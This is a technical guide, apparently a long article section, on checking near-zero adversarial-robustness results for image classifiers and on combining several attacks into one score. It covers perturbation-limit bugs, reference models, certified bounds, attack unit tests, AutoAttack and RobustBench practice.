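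A near-zero score on the model under test is much more credible if the same attack reproduces the known results for an adversarially trained network and an undefended one. If the attack also drives the adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero, the perturbation has probably exceeded its limit. If the undefended network keeps much of its accuracy, the attack is too weak.

A robust model's scores vary little between competent attacks. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, ran a range of attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation size of about 8/255. On each network, accuracy under the strongest attack was 2.3 to 6.1 points lower than under ordinary 100-step PGD. A new attack that takes such a network from 50% to 5% is therefore far more likely to contain a bug than to be a real improvement.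 Evaluators have many reference models to choose from. For example, the ten RobustBench models used to test *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated robustness-testing tool, have published scores from 43.21% to 70.69%.

The reference model must be robust at the epsilon being tested. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. A network trained against perturbations of 0.1 scored 72.98% at 0.1 but only 8.35% at 0.2. Another network of the same design, trained at 0.2, scored 68.24% at 0.2. An evaluator who used only the first network as a reference might wrongly conclude that 0.2 was too large for any classifier.

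Sometimes no good reference exists. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) used four standard training methods to produce eight CIFAR-10 networks, four trained at 8/255 and four at 16/255. The networks scored between 36% and 50% against attacks at 8/255, but only between 10% and 27% at 16/255. With two of the methods, training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 lowered the score at 16/255. A low score at 16/255 is therefore much less useful than one at 8/255 for telling a weak model from a strong one.

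Running an attack on reference models also helps check its code, because implementations of the same attack can differ widely in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a comparison of 102 attack implementations on nine networks. Each implementation's "optimality" score reflects how close it comes to the best result any of them achieved at each perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

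The check can miss a bug in an attack adapted to one defence, because the attack may contain code that never runs on the reference models. Measuring the saved examples covers that case.

### Lower epsilon until accuracy recovers

The most informative epsilon to try is zero, because the attack then can't change anything and accuracy must equal clean accuracy. If accuracy is lower, something other than the attack is damaging the images, such as clipping normalized values to the wrong range.

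The evaluator then raises epsilon in small steps. Croce and Hein did this with an undefended CIFAR-10 network in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). The lowest accuracy any of their attacks reached was 55.6% at 1/255, 21.2% at 2/255 and 5.4% at 3/255, so a score near zero at 8/255 is to be expected for a network like this. A weaker attack in the same comparison left accuracy at 60.2% at 3/255, so a gentle decline can also mean that the attack is weak.

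Known values like these can reveal a scaling error. If a similar undefended network drops to about 55% accuracy at a stated epsilon of 0.25/255, the actual perturbation is probably four times as large as stated. If accuracy stays near zero at every nonzero epsilon, however small, and perhaps even at zero, the code probably isn't enforcing the limit.

If accuracy recovers smoothly as epsilon is reduced, the code is probably enforcing the perturbation limit, and the results show roughly how large a perturbation the model can withstand. They don't establish which epsilon the evaluation should have used.

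### Have people label a sample

Human studies have found that perturbations within the usual limits sometimes change what people see, so the evaluator should have people label a random sample of the perturbed images that the model got wrong. The labellers shouldn't see the originals first, and the evaluator should mix in some unaltered images to measure how often people mislabel those.

A small sample is enough to find out whether changes in the true class could explain most of the failures. If people recognize the original class in all of 100 altered pictures, the true class has probably changed in fewer than 3% of all altered pictures.

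The pictures must come from the attack on the model under test, because attacks on robust networks more often change what people see than attacks on non-robust ones do. In an extreme case from Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack at 64/255 turned a bicycle into a snake, using parts of the frame as the snake's body.

Labelling can't replace measurement, because people may still recognize a picture whose perturbation is several times larger than the stated epsilon.

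### Compare with a certified bound

Some models come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a given size changes the answer for a particular picture. Interval bound propagation can provide one by calculating the range of values each unit in the network can take when the picture is perturbed within that limit. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The method repeats this calculation for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the limit can succeed.

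For the same model, pictures, norm and epsilon, the following must hold:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If an attack result is below the certified accuracy, something is wrong. Usually the attack has exceeded its perturbation limit, but the certificate could also be faulty. Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample within the certified size refutes a certificate. An ordinary robustness score already allows for some failures, so one counterexample can't refute it.

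The evaluator should compare results picture by picture. Suppose a certificate covers 300 of 1,000 pictures and the model still classifies 350 correctly under attack. These totals look consistent, but if the model misclassified even one of the 300 certified pictures under attack, there is an error somewhere.

Both figures must also come from the same set of pictures, because a network can score very low on hand-picked pictures and much higher on the full test set. Jung and Szyller chose 1% of a training set for being easy to attack, gave those pictures wrong labels and trained a network adversarially. They then looked for perturbations of up to 8/255 that would restore the original labels. The search succeeded on 91.10% of the pictures whose wrong labels the network had learned. An ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on only 36.82% of the pictures that the network classified correctly.

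Certificates from randomized smoothing need extra care. This method classifies many noisy copies of a picture, often a thousand or so, and takes a vote. Its guarantee applies to the vote, so fooling the underlying network on a single copy doesn't contradict it. The guarantee also has a small probability of being wrong.

Most models have no useful certificate. Carlini and colleagues note that the available methods often work only on networks designed for them. The check can reveal an error, but passing it is little evidence that the attack result is correct, because a certified accuracy of zero is consistent with any attack result.

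### Why accuracy should reach zero at a very large epsilon

Near-zero accuracy is the desired result when epsilon is large enough, though it is suspicious in some evaluations. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to keep raising epsilon until the attack succeeds on every image. With no limit on epsilon, a successful perturbation exists, so an attack that can't find one is faulty.

The accuracy to expect under attack depends on epsilon. At an L∞ epsilon of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture the same grey, which guarantees only that accuracy can fall to the level of guessing. With no limit on epsilon, the attacker can replace each picture with one that the model puts in a different class, which brings accuracy to zero.

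Many papers that propose defences report this test to show that the model isn't masking its gradients. Sriramanan and colleagues used it on their own training method, and accuracy under seven-step PGD fell to zero at large perturbations on all three of their datasets. They took this and several similar tests as confirmation that the model was "truly robust". That claim is too strong, because their ResNet-18 scored 53.08% under 100-step PGD at 8/255 but 47.30% under AutoAttack. An attack can therefore pass the test and still miss a fair number of adversarial examples.

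Attacks on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence worked well at large perturbations, which seemed to rule out gradient masking. At a perturbation size of 8/255, however, AutoAttack overstated the defence's accuracy by more than 50 points. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. Averaging over the defence's randomness revealed a smoother slope, with small spikes remaining. Such a slope can guide an attack that uses large perturbations, even if the spikes make it fail at small ones.

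Zero accuracy with no limit on perturbation size therefore shows only that the attack works at all. It doesn't measure the model's robustness and shouldn't be quoted as a robustness score.

### Test whether the attack is too weak

Correcting an oversized perturbation usually raises the score, and the evaluator then has to make sure that the corrected attack is strong enough. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a unit test for this. It plants adversarial examples in a modified copy of the model and checks whether the attack can find them:

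1. Take a test picture and draw many random perturbations well inside the permitted region, plus at least one on its edge.
2. Run all of these pictures through the network except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner pictures from those on the edge without error. If this proves impossible, skip the picture.
4. Attack the new classifier, starting from the original picture. The pictures on the edge are known adversarial examples, so a good attack should find one.

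The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack makes. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. In one case, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left some of the network's layers in training mode, which changed the model during the attack. Correcting this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 increased the test score to 100% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluation of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, and the attack passed on only 60% of the pictures.

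Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved pictures away from the model's predicted label rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this flaw because the modified classifier always starts with the right answer. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

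A near-zero result can still be valid if the attack fails the test. Four of the improved attacks in the study fell short of 95% but still broke their target defences.

While the unit test measures whether an attack works, the six indicators that Pintor and colleagues propose help to find out why it doesn't:

| Problem | How the indicator detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The calculation fails or returns only zeros | Use a smooth substitute for the component responsible |
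| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 points very close to the picture | Average over many random variations |
| Discarded success | An earlier perturbation fooled the model but the final one doesn't | Return the best perturbation found |
| Search ends too early | The last 10 steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more iterations or a different step size |
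| Wrong target | The perturbation fools a simplified model but not the full defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Search gets stuck | The attack fails even without a limit on perturbation size | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues check for the first two problems on a handful of pictures before running the full attack. Discarded successes were common. The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last perturbation even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original evaluation of one defence, this affected 33% of the pictures.

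The two reference models with sound evaluations triggered none of the six indicators. One published defence had been tested with only 10 steps of PGD, and it triggered the indicator for stopping too early on every image. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered its robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. But all six indicators detect problems that could make a score too high. None measures the finished perturbation, so an attack that exceeds epsilon could go undetected.

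Recording the step at which each picture first fools the model can also help. Durgule recorded this step, and the loss at every step, for 3,000 correctly classified pictures on each of three small Fashion-MNIST networks. The undefended network mostly failed at the first step, while the network adversarially trained at an epsilon of 0.2 classified many pictures correctly through all 20 steps. Durgule concludes that the number of steps to failure distinguishes robust models better than loss curves do. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average final losses (0.388 and 0.440), although their accuracies at an epsilon of 0.2 differed by 60 points.

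That comparison isn't quite fair, because Durgule recorded the loss curves at an epsilon of 0.1. At that epsilon the two networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%, so their loss curves should look alike. Those accuracies also imply that about 85% and 89% of the initially correct pictures are still classified correctly under attack, so the number of steps can't do much to distinguish the networks either. It is safer for evaluators to record both measures at the epsilon they intend to report.

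The step at which the network first misclassifies each picture is most useful for checking a near-zero result when read together with the size of the perturbation at that step. If most pictures are misclassified only after the perturbation exceeds epsilon, the fault is in how the attack limits the perturbation. Misclassification at the first step isn't suspicious in itself, since undefended networks often fail that quickly.

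### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. The designers of a CIFAR-10 classifier claim 45% robust accuracy at 8/255. An evaluator attacks 1,000 test images and measures 0.4%.

The evaluator saves the attacked images and measures them with a separate program, which finds changes of up to 32/255. The attack was working on ordinary pixel values but had divided epsilon by a standard deviation of 0.25, as if the values were normalized. After the evaluator removes the division, no change exceeds 8/255 and accuracy is 3.1%, compared with 91% on the original images.

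Random noise of 8/255 lowers accuracy only to 87%, so the perturbation isn't large enough to obscure the pictures. The corrected attack lowers accuracy to 0% on an undefended network and to 45.3% on a robust reference model, close to that model's published score of 44%. The faulty version had lowered the reference model's accuracy to 2%, so comparing it with the published score would also have revealed the error.

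The classifier's accuracy returns to 91% when epsilon is set to zero, and falls to 74% at 1/255, 52% at 2/255 and 19% at 4/255. This suggests that the model has some robustness, but only to smaller changes than its designers claimed.

People then label 100 of the misclassified pictures, mixed with 50 unaltered ones. They recognize the original class in 97 of the altered pictures and 49 of the unaltered ones. Even if 3% of all the failures were invalid and the evaluator counted them as correct, the score would rise only to about 6%.

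Finally, a certificate guarantees the right answer on 220 of the 1,000 pictures at 1/255, and the attack breaks none of them at that size. The certificate covers no pictures at 8/255, so it can't be used to check the 3.1% directly. The evaluator can still reject the 45% claim, because the attack found valid adversarial examples for far more pictures than that claim allows.

### From symptom to next test

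| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Saved pictures differ from the originals by more than epsilon | Missing projection, wrong starting picture or wrong units | Correct the limit and repeat the attack |
| Accuracy is low on the original pictures | Wrong labels, preprocessing or model settings | Reproduce the published clean accuracy |
| The attack reports near zero, but the saved pictures score much higher | Randomness in the defence, or different model settings during the attack | Classify each saved picture several times with the published defence |
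| Random noise of the same size ruins accuracy | Epsilon is too large, or the model is sensitive to noise | Apply the same noise to a robust reference model |
| A robust reference model also scores near zero | Oversized perturbation, or a reference trained for a smaller epsilon | Measure the saved pictures, then try a reference trained at this epsilon |
| Accuracy is below clean accuracy at an epsilon of zero | The code alters the pictures before the attack | Compare the attack's input with the original pictures |
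| People no longer see the original class | Epsilon is too large for this model and attack | Lower epsilon and have people label a new sample |
| The attack breaks a certified picture | Oversized perturbation, mismatched models or a faulty certificate | Check the norm, epsilon and model for that picture |
| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the perturbation | The attack is too weak | Run the unit test and the six indicators |
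| Near zero, with no fault in any check | The model isn't robust at this epsilon | Find the largest epsilon at which it keeps useful accuracy |

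## Combining attacks into one score, and whether to exclude some

Different models fail against different attacks, so a careful evaluator runs several and measures each model's accuracy against each one. Most readers want a single score per model. How the evaluator combines the accuracies determines how much one overtuned attack can lower that score, and whether excluding the attack would correct the score or unfairly inflate it.

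### Three ways to combine attacks

Let c(x, a) be 1 if the model still classifies picture x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Three combined scores are common:

per-input worst case = mean over pictures of ( lowest c(x, a) over attacks )

lowest single accuracy = lowest over attacks of ( mean c(x, a) over pictures )

mean accuracy = mean over attacks of ( mean c(x, a) over pictures )

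In the per-input worst case, a picture counts as correct only if it survives every attack. Suppose there are ten pictures, and one attack breaks pictures 1 to 5 while another breaks pictures 4 to 9. The accuracies are 50% and 40%, so the mean is 45% and the lowest single accuracy is 40%. Only picture 10 survives both attacks, so the per-input worst case is 10%.

The per-input worst case can never exceed the lowest single-attack accuracy, which can never exceed the mean. If all the attacks keep to the same limits, all three scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and the per-input worst case is the tightest. It also fits the definition of robustness best, because an attacker can use a different method on each picture. Carlini and colleagues recommend it, partly because it avoids conclusions such as "A is more robust against one attack and B against another". They add that the most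 effective single attack often gives a score very close to the per-input worst case. In Croce and Hein's published results for 46 deterministic models, the gap between these two scores was never more than 2.2 points.

The mean can be far from both. The table uses Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. FAB and Square are the third and fourth attacks in their ensemble, AutoAttack.

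| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Mean | Per-input worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 46.7% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 53.7% | 36.45% |
| Jacobian regularization | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 33.0% | 0.26% |
| Defence by Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 31.3% | 0.00% |

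Adversarial interpolation scores 7 points higher than adversarial training when results are averaged across attacks, but almost 8 points lower when each input is scored by its worst case. The last model averages 31.3% even though two of the four attacks succeeded on every image.

The mean also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. Adding nine more copies of the cross-entropy attack would raise the last model's mean from 31% to 72%, while the per-input worst case would stay at zero. Near-copies are common. Carlini and colleagues point out that PGD is almost the same as an older attack, the basic iterative method, apart from its random starting point.

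DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences, ranked defences by their average security. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) explained that a defence with 60% average robustness withstood 60% of attempts by an attacker who first picked a norm at random (L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45%, and L0, which counts the changed pixels, 5%) and then picked at random from the attacks available for that norm. No attacker would choose attacks this way. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC's average ranked one defence first even though earlier attacks had shown it to be weaker than Mądry and colleagues' defence under every norm.

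An average does make sense when nobody is choosing the perturbation to fool the model, as with common corruptions such as blur. Croce and colleagues use one for these on *RobustBench*.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack is the standard implementation of the per-input worst case. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, run once for 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class at a time. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
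3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again for nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 attempts per picture.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that work differently, so that a defence which disables one would still face the others. On at least one model, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the targeted DLR attack. On every model, at least one of the four worked well. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

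The program runs the attacks in order and gives each one only the pictures that survived the earlier attacks. This saves time without changing the combined score. But a standard run doesn't show how the later attacks would have done alone, so an evaluator who wants a mean score across the attacks, or a score that leaves one out, has to run each attack on every picture.

*RobustBench* sets epsilon for each leaderboard (the L∞ limit on ImageNet, for example, is 4/255), and its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. They exclude models whose gradients are mostly zero, models that use randomness, and models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. Standard attacks often fail on such models even when the models aren't robust.

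AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since an attack without gradients shouldn't find much that they missed. Croce and colleagues added the warning because one model's score fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when they ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy measured with any valid attack, so a stronger attack from outside can lower a model's published figure.

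This is still the usual practice in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely adopted framework. It adds that differences in network design, training budget and synthetic training data make it hard to tell which entries rank higher because of a better training method. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench: 98 for L∞ and 20 for L2 on CIFAR-10, 38 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model kept 75.28% accuracy at 8/255, and the average was 53.44%. None of the CIFAR-10 models was newer than 2024.

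Some papers also build their own ensemble. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the AutoAttack score alongside a per-input worst case over the clean image, FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The two PGD runs are similar, so this ensemble is less varied than you might expect from its length.

### Two models and an overtuned attack

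A weakness of worst-case scores is that one attack can decide them. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs three attacks on models A and B, and the third brings both models' scores close to zero.

| | First attack | Second attack | Third attack | Lowest, all three | Lowest, first two | Mean, all three | Mean, first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 52% | 1% | 1% | 52% | 36.0% | 53.5% |
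| Model B | 45% | 47% | 2% | 2% | 45% | 31.3% | 46.0% |

When A and B are each scored by their lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks, B ranks first. Without the third attack, A leads by 7 points on the same measure. A has the higher mean accuracy either way, although including the third attack cuts its lead from 7.5 points to 4.7.

The per-input worst-case accuracy can't be calculated from these accuracies alone, because it depends on whether the attacks broke the same pictures. With all three attacks, it is at most 1% for A and 2% for B. With only the first two, it is between 7% and 52% for A and between 0% and 45% for B. A's would be 7% if the two attacks broke entirely different pictures. The evaluator would need to compare results picture by picture to confirm that A leads without the third attack.

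B's lead under the third attack is also statistically weak. On a test set of 1,000 pictures, B would still classify 20 correctly and A would classify 10. If these are 30 different pictures, two equally robust models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

### The case for leaving the attack out

One argument for excluding the third attack is that it doesn't measure robustness to small changes. Carlini makes this objection to parts of DEEPSEC, which tested L∞ perturbations of up to 0.6. At that size, an attacker can replace any picture with a faint copy of any other, using pixel values between 0.4 and 0.6. A limit on perturbation size is meant to keep the true label the same, and a limit of 0.6 doesn't do that. If the third attack in the example allowed perturbations that large, the 1% and 2% figures wouldn't show how well A and B handle small changes.

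The argument is sound, but it applies only to attacks whose perturbation limits differ from the evaluation's. It is not a reason to exclude an attack that searched better within the same limits, using more iterations or a step size that suits these two models.

A second argument for excluding an attack is that it can't tell models apart if every model fails it. When Brendel and colleagues compared attacks, they avoided perturbation sizes that would leave accuracy near zero. But a robustness score is supposed to measure each model, and ranking them is secondary. If two models fail on almost every picture within the stated limits, a buyer choosing between them needs to know that neither is robust. Near-zero scores may also reflect which models were tested. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Three ended up below 0.3% accuracy and the other 22 between 27% and 60%, so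 someone who had tested only those three might have blamed the attack.

A difference of ten pictures out of 1,000 may be noise, so it would be absurd to declare B the winner because those ten pictures overturned a 7-point lead. The evaluator can instead report that both models score close to zero and that the difference between them is too small to matter. Deleting the third attack would replace this tie with a ranking based on attacks that missed most of the adversarial examples.

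### The case for keeping it

Real attackers use whatever works, so an attacker who had all three methods would use the third. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as necessary to find the best attack. They apply this even to research unrelated to security, because anyone who wants to know how badly a model can fail needs its worst case.

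Real attackers face limits too. Someone who must get a picture past a human moderator can't turn it grey, however thorough they are. This supports excluding attacks that break the stated limits, but it gives no reason to exclude an attack that stays within them.

Allowing exclusions also lets the designers of a defence discard attacks that defeat it. For example, two attacks reduced the accuracy of the last model in the table of real results to 0.00%. If its designers could call both overtuned and drop them, the lowest remaining score would be 35.82% under Square, higher than the 31.4% that their own paper reported. Nobody suggests that they did this. But the attacks that designers of a weak defence would most like to exclude are the ones that expose its weakness, and readers can't distinguish these from overtuned attacks by the score alone.

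Agreeing on a rule beforehand would limit this abuse, but the cut-off still has to be chosen. Suppose the rule excludes any attack under which every model scores below 5%. It excludes the third attack, and A ranks first. If we then add a model C that scores 40% under the third attack, the rule no longer excludes that attack, and B overtakes A even though neither model has changed. Someone could therefore promote A or B by choosing which other models to include.

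Every benchmark has arbitrary thresholds, but a badly placed cut-off for excluding attacks changes the published result. If AutoAttack's warning level of 0.2 points is slightly wrong, the consequence is only a little extra testing or a missed warning.

### Whether the attacks share a threat model

Most of these arguments depend on whether the third attack had the same constraints as the first two. Suppose the first two used an L∞ epsilon of 8/255.

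If the third attack also used 8/255, and a separate program confirms that its saved images are within the limit, then A's robust accuracy is at most 1% and B's at most 2%, however the evaluator tuned the attack. The scores of 52% and 45% are also upper bounds, but very loose ones, and leaving out the third attack would mean publishing figures that the evaluator knows are too high.

If the third attack used 32/255, the results are compatible because they apply to different perturbation sizes. The scores are at most 52% and 45% at 8/255, and at most 1% and 2% at 32/255. An evaluator who chooses to report robustness at 8/255 can leave out the third attack without hiding anything, provided they label the score with that perturbation size.

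If the third attack was supposed to use 8/255 but a bug let it reach 32/255, the evaluator should fix the code and rerun the attack rather than drop it, because the corrected version may still be the strongest of the three. When Zhang and colleagues fixed their attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, it still removed most of the defence's accuracy.

An attacker's knowledge is part of the threat model too. AutoAttack combines three attacks that use gradients with one that doesn't, which is legitimate because an attacker who knows the whole model can choose to ignore the gradients. But if a defence is claimed to resist only attackers who can't see inside the model, attacks that use its gradients don't belong in the score.

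### One score for several kinds of perturbation

A combined score across threat models can be meaningful. An evaluator may want to know whether a model is robust to an attacker who can choose between an L∞ change of up to 8/255 and an L2 change of up to 0.5. This is itself a threat model, and the correct score for it is the per-input worst case over both kinds of attack.

Combining several epsilons of the same norm achieves much less than combining different norms. Every perturbation within 8/255 is also within 32/255, so an attacker allowed either limit can do no more than one limited to 32/255. With perfect attacks, the per-input worst case over epsilons of 2/255, 8/255 and 32/255 would equal the score at 32/255 alone. Different norms can allow different perturbations, as L∞ at 8/255 and L2 at 0.5 do on CIFAR-10, so each can catch failures that the other can't.

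Worst-case accuracy becomes very low as the list of permitted perturbations grows. *Auto-ART* summarizes a 2023 benchmark called MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Over all 180 combinations, worst-case accuracy was lower than random guessing, even for models whose average had improved. In *Auto-ART*'s own tests of leading models under several norms, the average was 23.5 points higher than the worst case.

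A worst case over 180 combinations therefore can't distinguish the models, which is the same fault an overtuned attack has. The average distinguishes them but describes an attacker who picks a method at random, an objection Carlini raised against DEEPSEC. Separate scores avoid both problems and show which perturbations a model can't handle, which is usually what its designers need to find out.

### What stays in dispute

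Whether to exclude an attack depends on what the score is meant to measure, and people can disagree about that. Suppose one group thinks a perturbation of 16/255 leaves a photograph's content intact and another thinks it often doesn't. They can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to include an attack of that size in the headline score. Evidence from human labelling can narrow the disagreement but not end it, because no single limit suits every picture.

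The same problem can arise within the agreed limit. Two attacks at 8/255 may differ in how often they turn a cat into something that people also see as a bird. If such pictures account for part of the stronger attack's lead, the evaluator can have people check them and remove the ones that no longer show their original class, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for their strongest CIFAR-10 model. This is much safer than removing the whole attack, because it keeps all the valid breaks. At 8/255, though, invalid pictures lower a score by a few points at most, so removing them wouldn't rescue A or B.

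Some defences have no clear threat model. Their designers may claim general robustness without specifying an epsilon. The evaluator then has to choose an epsilon, and the designers can always reply that they meant a smaller one.

### Attacks that researchers have dropped

It is hard to find published cases in which researchers removed an attack or an epsilon from a combined score because every model scored near zero. The closest are studies that chose epsilon so that scores would not fall near zero. Brendel and colleagues did this to make attacks easier to compare, and Kang and colleagues did it when calibrating their attacks. Both studies chose which epsilons to report, but neither removed a failed test from a worst-case score.

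Researchers who drop an attack usually say it is too weak or too slow. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of AutoAttack because it is much less effective than the others on the models tested, and cites Bartoldson and colleagues' setup as a precedent. It also shortens the remaining attacks to save computing time. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

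For a worst-case score, adding a weak attack can't raise the result and only takes more time. Leaving it out is fairly safe, but an attack that is useless on most models may be the only one that works on another. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) ran AutoAttack with and without its later stages on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. On three adversarially trained models, FAB and Square together added at most 0.2 percentage points to the share of pictures broken. On one of these models, they increased the running time from 556 to 2,449 seconds. On the fourth model, which relied on gradient masking, the two Auto-PGD attacks broke 75.6% of the pictures, FAB added nothing, and Square raised the total to 86.5%.

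An evaluator who had dropped Square after testing the first three models would have overstated the fourth model's robustness by 11 points. FAB had no effect in these runs, but that doesn't mean it is a poor attack, because it runs third and is tried only on the pictures that the first two attacks couldn't break. On the adversarially trained network in the table above, FAB alone reduced accuracy to 44.75%, within half a point of the best single attack.

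Other studies confirm that the best attack varies from model to model. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, assembled 576 attacks from interchangeable parts of known ones and took the lowest accuracy that any of them achieved at each budget. Which attack did best depended on the dataset, the threat model and whether the model had been trained to resist attack. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) tested networks that label every pixel of a picture and recorded which attack found the smallest successful perturbation for each picture. Two attacks did so most often overall, but on two of the networks another family of attacks did so for a significant share of the pictures.

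The main reason to run fewer attacks is to save time. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, note that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train. They wanted to test ImageNet models on a million images, so they looked for a stronger single attack. Theirs maximizes the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. It was consistently more effective than earlier single attacks on 29 of the top models on RobustBench. They still combined it with other attacks for when thoroughness matters more than speed.

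### Luck in randomized defences

Within one threat model, a picture normally counts as broken after a single valid break. The exception is when the defence makes random choices each time it classifies a picture, because one wrong answer may be due to chance.

Suppose a model gets a certain picture wrong on 5% of its random draws, whichever attack is used. An evaluator who tries 20 attacks and checks each result once has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one error. If every picture in the test set were like this, the per-input worst-case accuracy would be about 36%, although accuracy under each attack is 95%. Adding more attacks would push the worst-case score towards zero, even if none of them had any effect on the model.

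The remedy is the same as for luck within a single attack, which is to classify the saved pictures again with new random draws. A picture that succeeded by luck will fool the model on about 5% of the new draws, and a real adversarial example will do so much more often. The score becomes:

robust accuracy = mean over pictures of ( lowest over attacks of the probability of a correct answer )

Estimating that probability from a few draws can again make the score depend on luck. Suppose the evaluator classifies the result of each of the 20 attacks five times and keeps the attack with the most errors. On average, that attack will cause errors on about 28% of its five draws, so accuracy will appear to be 72% instead of 95%. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the most damaging attack with one set of draws and measuring its effect with another.

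Croce and Hein repeated their tests of randomized defences five times and used, for each picture, the attack that did best on average over the five runs. For one defence, the best single attack left 48.81% accuracy and the combination left 45.56%, a larger gap than they found for any deterministic model. Luck has less effect when so few attacks are combined, but it may still explain part of this gap, and part may come from attacks succeeding on different pictures.

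Randomness can also make a defence look too strong. An attack that follows the gradient from a single draw may be following noise, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They left FAB out of three of the nine tests because it stops at or just beyond the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different draw can restore the correct answer. *Auto-ART* lists too few random draws among the common faults in published evaluations and suggests at least 50 for defences that clean up a picture with a diffusion model before classifying it. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness to one value first, because if the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it.

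Whether a lucky error counts depends on how many attempts the threat model allows. If an attacker can upload 20 versions of a picture to a content filter and needs only one to get through, 64% is the right chance of success for the example picture. But uploading the original picture 20 times would work just as well, so the weakness is the filter's error rate and has little to do with adversarial examples.

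### Ways to report the result

An evaluator worried about overtuned attacks can write the exclusion rule before running any of them. The best rules depend on whether an attack was valid, not on how low the score was. For example, the evaluator could have a separate program check each attack's saved images, then count every attack whose images stay within the stated epsilon under the stated norm and exclude the rest. With this rule, the designers of a weak defence can't exclude a valid attack just because it succeeds.

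A rule for choosing epsilon may need to use scores, but they should come from reference models outside the comparison. For example, the evaluator could test only at sizes where a known robust network keeps at least 25% accuracy. Adding model C would then not change how A and B compare. However, the reference can become outdated, because a size that was too large for any network in 2019 may be reasonable now.

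The rule can also be stricter about removing valid attacks after seeing the results than about adding them, because adding a valid attack can only bring a worst-case score closer to the truth. RobustBench does this in effect by running a fixed set of attacks on every model and including a column for any lower accuracy found later. However, if evaluators add attacks for some models and not others, the ranking becomes unfair to the models they examined most closely.

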